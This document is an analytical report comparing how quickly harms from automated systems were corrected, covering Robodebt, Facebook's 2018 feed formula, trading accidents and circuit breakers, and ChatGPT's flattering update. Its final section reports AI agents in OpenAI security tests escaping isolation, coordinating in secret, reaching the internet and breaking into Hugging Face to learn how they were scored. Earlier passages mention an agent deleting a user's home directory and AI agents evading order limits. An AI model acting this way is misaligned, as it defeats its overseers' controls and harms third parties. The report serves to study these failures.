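The Royal Commission, set up in 2022 after a change of government, made thousands of documents public. These led two recipients to challenge the 2021 settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. On 23 June 2026, Beach (2026) approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He expected the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, more than eleven years after the first newspaper reports. In August, the company that had financed the challenge appealed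 over its share, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. In September, Parliament passed a law to exempt the new compensation from tax and benefit tests.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include cancelled debts that the government never had a right to collect. Refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion.

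The government could return the money, but the harm to some people was permanent. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after such a death, if they were close to the person who died.

### What the extra speed and the slow response each added

The Robodebt figures are good enough to estimate roughly how much the harm rate and the correction time each contributed to the total harm.

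At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have completed about 88,000 in the 4.4 years the scheme lasted. Robodebt raised unlawful debts against 433,000 people in 1.15 million reviews, or about 38 people for every 100 reviews. If staff had made the same mistake at the same rate and reviewed each person once, about 33,000 people would have received unlawful debts. This estimate is probably too high, because staff asked employers for exact figures before raising a debt.

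The government could also have used the automated system but stopped it as soon as the errors became public. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people.

| Scenario | People with averaged debts |
|---|---|
| Automated rate, stopped in November 2019 (what happened) | 433,000 |
| Automated rate, stopped in late January 2017 | about 99,000 |
| Old staff rate, stopped in November 2019 | at most about 33,000, if staff erred no more often than the computer |

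On these assumptions, the higher rate multiplied the number of people harmed by at least 13, and the slow response multiplied it by more than four. About four-fifths of all reviews were in phases that began in early 2017 or later, when the government already had ample warning.

Even an excellent response would not have offset the system's speed. At 20,000 notifications a week, the system took just over four weeks to start as many reviews as staff would have completed in 4.4 years. To keep the total that low, someone would have had to recognise the problem and stop the system by the end of October 2016, before the press began covering the story.

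### Whether automation was to blame

Robodebt can also be understood as an unlawful policy that officials protected, with the computer only increasing the number of victims. Strong evidence supports this view. The 2015 version relied on staff instead of the online system, but it used the same rule, raising debts from tax records when people did not reply. When the online system later failed, the department brought in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, but averaging continued. Involving more people did not help because nobody with the power to change the rule did so.

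The evidence that officials behaved badly has also become stronger. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and said a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He had not seen the documents the Royal Commission later uncovered. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. The class action ended in a settlement, so no trial tested the claim that officials knowingly broke the law.

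This explains why the response took so long, and it shows that automation was not the root cause. A computer applying a lawful rule would have raised far fewer false debts, however quickly it worked. But without automation, officials could not have promised savings from hundreds of thousands of reviews, so Cabinet might never have seen the proposal. Automation also removed the officer who might have phoned an employer, learned that a job had ended in December and closed the case.

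The old system's slowness protected people, though only because staff were expensive. It limited the number of mistakes without helping anyone correct them, and the institutions that should have corrected them remained just as slow after automation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that address that slowness. It proposed publishing important tribunal rulings, considering a body to audit automated decisions, and having the two agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Under the three-month rule, Social Services would have had to finalise the August 2018 draft, or record why it had not, by November of that year. The last version of Robodebt, which had started only a month earlier, went on to carry out 247,459 reviews.

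## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the slower pace of research

In January 2018, Facebook changed how its software chose posts for more than two billion people. Each user saw only one feed and could not tell what the old formula would have shown them. By contrast, Robodebt's victims received letters stating what the government thought they owed, and some could compare the sum with old payslips. Facebook's staff worked out the new formula in just over a month, but the largest experiments on the feed's political effects did not appear until five and a half years after the change.

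### How Facebook orders posts

When someone opens Facebook, it usually has more than a thousand posts to choose from. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explain that a quick model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the person is to like, share or comment on each one. The software combines these predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts first. The whole process takes about a second.

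The Knight First Amendment Institute describes the core of such a formula, using the one Twitter published. The software multiplies the probability of each response by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted chance of response $k$, and $w_k$ is the points the company gives that response. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook's 2018 scale gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a comment of at least five words 30 points. Facebook reduced the total if the people interacting were not close, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

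The table applies these weights to two invented posts from friends, a photo and an article. The photo's emoji reactions are all hearts, and the article's are all angry faces. The chances are far higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Photo of a dog | Article attacking a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a long comment | 1% | 3% |
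| Score if every response counts 1 point | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Score with the 2018 weights | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| The same, with angry faces worth nothing | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The dog post ranks first when all interactions have equal weight, but under the 2018 weights the article scores twice as high, even though the posts and the reader are the same. Removing the points for angry reactions does not return the dog post to first place, because a furious comment still earns 30 points, the same as a kind one.

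### A formula in a month, and warnings within a year

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. That November, the managers of its News Feed chose "meaningful social interactions" as their new goal, and staff had until the end of the year to decide how much each kind of interaction should count in the ranking formula. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and studied whether extra likes or comments led people to post more. The company says it also ran three tests of the formula on some users before the launch, at various strengths.

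Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change on 11 January 2018. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that internal documents gave another motive, the fear that people who commented less would eventually leave.

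That summer, many users told Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts spread best and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers found in November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. By April 2019 political parties in several countries were complaining too. One party in Poland estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

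Facebook corrected a different fault in the formula much sooner. In April 2018 it noticed that the change was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had a different mix for 11 countries, with more video. Managers watched daily use closely, as the fast computer makers in Eisenhardt's study watched their orders, but that figure did not show a Polish party's decision to attack its opponents more often.

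### Fixes accepted and refused

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the person who wrote them. He warned that harmful content could go viral, "often before we can catch it". His colleagues later focused on another part of the ranking formula, which raised a post's score if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, removing this part for posts about politics and health reduced false content, and Facebook removed it for those posts in the spring of 2020.

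Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it noticeably reduced interactions.

Facebook did make another change that autumn, cutting the value of the angry face to zero after an earlier cut to 1.5 points. According to Nieman Lab (2021), company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were just as active as before. The correction had taken more than two and a half years, even though it caused no measured drop in activity. Stepanov's proposal was a different change and might have reduced activity.

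Facebook could test such changes quickly. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, describes a one-month trial in countries at risk of violence. One measure was a "speed limit" on posts being reshared in quick succession. Staff liked it because it did not require anyone to judge what a post said, and fact-checkers and software covered those countries poorly. The speed limit was a deliberate substitute for the slowness of older media, which Facebook's main product had removed.

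### Publication and Facebook's reply

In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. The public learned of the warnings in September, three years and eight months after the launch, when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. Other news organisations followed on 25 October, NBC San Diego reported.

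In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice president, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of inventing motives. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised news coverage that focused on the angry face, because Facebook had given hearts and sad faces the same extra weight.

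Peretti and the parties had also lost readers and had reasons to blame Facebook, and nobody can observe what politics would have been like if Facebook had kept the old formula. The evidence that the change made whole countries angrier is therefore weak. There is much better evidence that Facebook's own researchers saw publishers and parties turning to outrage in response to the new formula and told the company within about a year.

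### Experiments published almost three years later

Seventeen outside academics worked with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, on experiments during the 2020 American election. They randomly assigned some consenting users to use a different feed or to stop using the platform, then compared their survey answers with those of other participants. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers' conclusions.

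| Change for the chosen users | Facebook users in the study | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, for three months | about 23,000 | Less time on Facebook and more content from untrustworthy sources, with no detectable effect on polarisation |
| No reshared posts, for three months | about 23,000 | Less political news and less knowledge of the news, with no detectable effect on polarisation |
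| About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources, for three months | about 23,000 | Less uncivil language in the feed, with no detectable effect on polarisation |
| No Facebook at all, for six weeks | about 20,000 | Less political activity online, and almost no effect on polarisation |

The three feed experiments ran from late September to late December 2020. Their results appeared in July 2023, and the fourth study followed in 2024. Haugen told senators in October 2021 that she favoured showing the newest posts first. Researchers had finished testing that idea nine months earlier, but the senators could not see the results for another 21 months.

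The experiments also came too late to test the 2018 formula. Facebook planned to stop counting angry faces around 1 October 2020, about a week after the experiments began.

These trials were also not designed to detect the harm that the Polish party described. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* explains that most such trials change one person's social media use but not their friends' use. Politicians who write angry posts because Facebook spreads them have no reason to stop when only 23,000 people get a different feed.

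Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, add that the effects of years of exposure are unlikely to wear off in a few weeks. They also object to uneven standards of proof. In the study of people who left Facebook, votes for Trump fell by 2.6%. If leaving had no effect, the chance of a result at least that large would be 1.5%, below the usual limit of 5%. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the figure to 7.6%, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. Such a correction is good practice, because a study that tests enough outcomes will find some effects by luck. But Meta's researchers had accepted a limit of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being.

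### The feed changed during the experiment

In early November 2020, Facebook introduced temporary emergency measures to limit false claims of election fraud. In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that the measures had distorted the comparison between the ranked feed and the one that showed the newest posts first. They found that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter after the measures began. Participants who kept the ranked feed therefore saw less misinformation than usual for about half the experiment. Readers could have concluded that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, when it may have done so only while the measures were in place.

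The original researchers stood by their work. The criticism does not show that their comparison was wrong for the autumn of 2020, and it has much less bearing on the results about polarisation. But unlike a drug in a clinical trial, Facebook's feed changed during the study, and *Science* did not publish an analysis of how this affected the results until 14 months after the study came out.

### Orben and Matias on slow evidence

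Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that delays like these reinforce themselves. The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, summarises the cycle. Technology companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who have less money and limited access to data. Good causal evidence then arrives too late to help governments regulate. With little prospect of regulation, the companies have even less reason to study safety. They can also cite the missing evidence as grounds to wait, as chemical firms did.

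Orben and her co-author Nathan Matias propose three main remedies. The first is a public registry where people report harms, similar to those for polluted rivers and car crashes. In response to their paper, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports wrote *Bad If True*, which describes a related list of unconfirmed harms that would be serious if real. Harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in, so that scientists knew what to study and companies had early notice.

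They also want researchers to test possible solutions while still investigating the harm, instead of waiting for proof. A trial of a safer feed can show both whether it helps and whether the ordinary feed does damage.

The third remedy is "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting such tests. Panels of affected people, or groups of experts who make rapid assessments, could set the standard. The standard would fall further if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, so that companies could no longer gain time through secrecy.

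A registry would probably have done little about the 2018 change. Users did not know enough about it to report it, and Facebook's staff had already found the problem. Access to the company's data and internal research would have helped more. Since October 2025, European Union rules have let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms.

### The case against acting on thin evidence

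The World Happiness Report (2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence may not work and can do unintended harm. For example, the best experiment available suggests that if Congress had adopted Haugen's proposal to require feeds to show the newest posts first, polarisation would not have changed much and people might have seen more from untrustworthy sources.

Zuckerberg justified Facebook's 2018 ranking change with research on passive use, and staff put it into effect within weeks. A 2022 review by Patti Valkenburg and colleagues found that most studies did not support the idea that passive use is bad for well-being and active use is good. Facebook had changed the feeds of two billion people based on a doubtful finding, and the change created a new problem.

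Orben herself has argued for patience. In the undated interview *The Need for Nuance in the Tech Use Debate*, Neri summarises Orben's view as letting properly conducted science take its course, which takes time. This is compatible with Orben's later proposal if the lower standard applies only to experiments. She describes it as a standard for starting to test interventions, and a company can end a trial on 1% of users in a day if it goes badly.

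Some governments and officials want to go further than testing. Australia barred children under 16 from most large social media platforms in December 2025, while researchers still disagreed about the harm. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* notes that a former US Surgeon General wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that social media would have to be shown to be safe. American law treated thalidomide this way in 1960. Applied to social media, the rule would delay useful changes as well as harmful ones. A platform that changes its software every week could not practically wait for a full review each time, so the rule would have to cover only the largest changes.

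### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers have found ways to study feeds without asking the company. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension for X, formerly Twitter, that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the opposing party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts up or down as volunteers scrolled. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 American election campaign, seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The researchers said this was comparable to roughly three years of change in American opinion. The effect is small, and nobody knows whether it would last.

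X lets people choose between a ranked feed and one that shows the newest posts first. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues paid almost 5,000 American users to stay with one or the other for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on some political questions. Those who switched away from it did not move back, apparently because they kept following conservative accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

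If Facebook's ranking worked in a similar way to X's in 2023, the 2020 experiment that showed the newest posts first could have missed the ranking's influence, because it switched ranking off for people who had used ranked feeds for years. This is only a possibility, because X had a different owner, formula and audience.

These methods don't require permission, but they don't remove the other delays. Piccardi's results appeared in November 2025, more than a year after the experiment, and Gauthier's appeared in February 2026, after about two and a half years. X could have changed its formula many times in that time.

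### Tracking complaints about AI

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried a quicker method for AI products. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model selected about 575,000 that described harms from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. For example, reports of AI agents taking actions their users had not approved rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

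Some changes were visible in the posts within days. Posts from people grieving for a discontinued chatbot jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. But the researchers were looking back at events whose dates they knew. A monitoring team would have to recognise an important rise as it happened and tell it apart from many false alarms.

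The selection was also imperfect. Two researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had chosen and found that 15 were not really about AI harms. Of 50 posts it had rejected, only one should have been included. The paper therefore reports that the model found 97% of the relevant posts. That figure is based on equal numbers of chosen and rejected posts, but the model rejected about nine posts for every one it chose. If one in 50 is typical of the rejected posts, the model missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80%, though a single error is too few for a reliable estimate.

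A more serious limitation for cases like Facebook's is that people mostly report harm to themselves, as more than 70% of the posts did. Someone in Poland who saw angrier politics in 2018 would have had no reason to complain about a ranking formula.

### A correction in four days

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed a harmful software change almost as quickly as it had made it. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was absurdly flattering. Users posted conversations in which it praised ridiculous business ideas and congratulated someone for giving up their medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

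| | Facebook's 2018 formula | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 11 January 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
| Company staff recognise the problem | by November 2018 | 27 April 2025 |
| Main correction | partial changes from spring 2020 | complete withdrawal by 29 April 2025 |
| Approximate correction time | more than two years | four days |

Both companies could change their software in a day, so the speed of the technology does not explain the difference. Anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation and post a screenshot, whereas Facebook's researchers had to compare thousands of posts to find the problem with its ranking. OpenAI also had a working earlier version to return to, and the flattery was embarrassing.

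OpenAI had missed a chance to prevent the problem. Some of its expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably favoured agreeable answers. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, so a milder form might have escaped notice. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so four days was long enough for many of them to receive bad advice.

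Users' complaints helped end the flattery in April. In August, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, complaints from the many people who missed its warmth helped bring it back for a time. A company that responds quickly to its users will correct the harms they dislike, but it may also restore harmful things they enjoy.

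## Automated trading: losses in minutes and the pauses built in afterwards

OpenAI took four days to withdraw its flattering chatbot. That would be far too slow on American stock exchanges, where software places most orders, often in less than a thousandth of a second. Finance therefore has the longest record of harm done at machine speed. Two American accidents, in 2010 and 2012, each lasted less than an hour. Regulators investigated both in detail and then tightened the safeguards.

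### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with one large order, according to an account published that September by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this account at length. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

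The company used a program that sold contracts at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts partly by hand.

High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second and rarely holds a position for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. Few others were buying, so they traded with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program counted these trades as volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with this rule sells 900 in the next. If fast traders swap contracts back and forth until the minute's volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even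 though no new buyer has appeared.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds, as it did automatically whenever a chain of waiting orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level.

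The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling because there were hardly any buyers for the automatic sell orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, some at a penny. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. They chose the 60% limit after the trades had taken place, so anyone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price had to accept the loss.

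### Stopping a crash without knowing its cause

Researchers still dispute the official explanation. Kirilenko and his colleagues had records of every account that traded the E-mini, and found that the fast traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. They absorbed little of the selling. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was selling 75,000.

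Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of the fund's orders specified a minimum price, so its program sold less indiscriminately than the official account suggests. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing huge orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but some economists doubt that his orders had much effect on the price that day.

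The pause worked even though no one knew what had caused the fall. The E-mini recovered within 23 minutes of the pause, nearly five months before regulators published their explanation and five years before Sarao's arrest.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had no comparable automatic stop in the system that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a software installation error cost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

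The system split customers' orders into smaller ones. Knight was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, because no procedure required it. The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, without testing whether Power Peg would still stop once it had filled an order.

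When the market opened at 9:30, seven of Knight's servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes.

Starting at 8:01, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". This warning gave staff 89 minutes in which they could have prevented the loss, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

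Senior staff saw a huge position building up when trading opened, so detection was quick and most of the 45 minutes was response time. The monitoring screen lagged under the heavy volume, and the account mixed trades from several sources, which made them hard to trace. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the error while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

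The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any system that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by almost $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been roughly $140,000.

The market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors or duplicates. Knight had concluded in its own review that it complied, after checking mainly that its existing controls worked. It paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

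Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of the stocks, those whose prices had moved the most. Cancelling more trades would have shifted losses to people who had traded with Knight in good faith. Knight bore nearly all the remaining loss, needed a $400 million rescue within days, and merged with a rival the following year.

### Limits and halts

American exchanges and brokers now have several automatic safeguards. The table gives the main thresholds for shares priced above $3.

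| Safeguard | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's order limits | Set in advance by each broker | The order never reaches the market |
| Price bands for one share | 5% from the recent average price for large companies, 10% for most others | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
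| Level 2 | 13% fall | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Level 3 | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |

Order limits work best if nobody can override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. The trader also received a pop-up with 711 warnings, but it showed only the first 18 lines and let the trader dismiss all the warnings at once. About $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, were sold before the trader cancelled the order, and European markets briefly fell.

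The bands for single shares rarely lead to a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a share reached its limit and 10,763 pauses, so about nine times out of ten the share moved off its limit within 15 seconds. But many pauses at once can cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not easily work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, and the prices of several funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

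Market-wide halts are much older. Exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, they were triggered only once before 2020, in October 1997. The flash crash did not trigger them because the first threshold was then a 10% fall. Exchanges lowered it to 7% afterwards.

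The Covid crash of March 2020 set off four level 1 halts in ten days, one of them a second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, because quoted prices were less volatile after trading resumed. However, the group consisted of exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging its own system, and prices might have settled anyway. The market closed below the level at which it had halted on three of the four days, but this does not mean the halts failed, because the pandemic was a good reason for shares to fall and the halts were meant only to make the fall more orderly.

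### A delay too short for people to notice

IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This is too short for a person to reconsider an order, unlike a waiting period that lasts days.

IEX's delay is meant to protect slower traders from faster ones. When the price of a future rises in Chicago, a fast trader can buy the related shares in New York before the sellers raise their prices. The delay gives IEX's computers time to adjust some waiting orders first. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found that such races to trade first accounted for about a fifth of trading in London's largest shares, and that the winner was typically ahead by only 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

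The delay is therefore long enough to affect these races, but it would not have helped Knight, because the firm's faulty orders would have reached the market at the same rate, only a fraction of a second later. Another exchange, NYSE American, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after share prices collapsed the previous summer. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

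According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. on Monday 4 January, the first trading day, and the 7% threshold at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it fell 5% in the first 12 minutes and reached 7% about a minute after the pause ended. The exchanges suspended the rule from Friday. A spokesman quoted in Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good.

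The thresholds were too close together. After the first pause, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, and crossing the second stops trading for only 15 minutes.

Economists call this rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues found that as the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely and more traders wanted to trade at once. They did not find this in a comparison period without the rule. But ordinary volatility did not increase. Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market.

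The circuit breaker probably hastened selling that would have happened anyway. Jian and colleagues attribute the pattern to the circuit breaker partly because they saw no major economic news that week, but weak factory figures came out on the Monday, the central bank let the currency weaken on the Thursday, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on the Friday. The index also fell by roughly another 15% in the three weeks after the rule ended.

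It is less clear whether the American halts have a magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices swing more as a halt approaches, making the halt more likely, and data that support it. But the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020. If the effect exists in America, it is much weaker than in China, since none of those four halts led to a second one the same day.

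### Why trading errors can be corrected in time

Harm done at machine speed is unusually easy to correct in financial markets. Everyone can see prices, so a sudden fall is obvious even when nobody can explain it. The harm is mostly financial, and exchanges can reverse some of it by cancelling trades. They can also halt all trading at once under automatic rules.

Other fields have some of these features but not all of them.

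| Case | Harm quickly visible? | Reversible? | Can one body stop it? | Automatic stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange trading | Yes, if prices move suddenly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Robodebt | Yes, within months | The debts, but not the deaths | Yes, the government | No |
| Facebook's 2018 formula | Only to company researchers | Unknown | Yes, the company | No |
| CFCs | No | Only over decades | No, it took a treaty | No |
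| Air strikes in Iran | Sometimes | No | Yes, the military command | No |

The automatic stop is the rarest of these and, for sudden harms, probably the most valuable. The Australian government could have set one for Robodebt, for example by suspending the system if tribunals overturned more than a certain share of its debts. Such a rule needs a number that reliably shows when something is wrong. A share price comes close, but Facebook had no comparable measure of how angry politics was becoming. Stopping also has to be safer than continuing. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a hospital can't suspend treatment that easily.

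Even in finance, halting trading for everyone takes preparation. In March 2020, the Chicago futures exchange learned of the halts on a conference call and then had to halt its own trading manually. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 more contracts. Some firms must now take part in a yearly rehearsal, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

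The price bands for single shares apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so they do not cover the overnight trading that exchanges planned to start in December 2026. In May the LULD committee was still preparing a proposal for overnight bands.

### What regulators expect from AI

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might all sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said that a model trained to make profits could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In December 2025 FINRA, which regulates American brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

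Existing circuit breakers depend only on prices, so they would respond to a crash whether AI or older software caused it. Harm that builds up without a sudden price movement would not trigger them. In simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, for example, trading programs that learned from experience came to avoid competing with each other, although nobody had programmed them to and they could not communicate. This raised their profits at other traders' expense.

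Order limits also work on any software that cannot change them. Knight's faulty program repeated the same mistake, but an AI agent told to complete a sale might respond to a blocked order by splitting it into smaller ones or sending it through another broker, and each order could then pass the limits.

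## AI agents at AI companies: how long people take to notice and intervene

In July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) worked around their limits during security tests at OpenAI. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises in computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Hundreds found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the exercises were impossible, and the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises.

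METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, published it on 26 August. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, and most of the dates in the table come from that report. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
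| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
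| 11 July, 04:38 | First obtained internal data from Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
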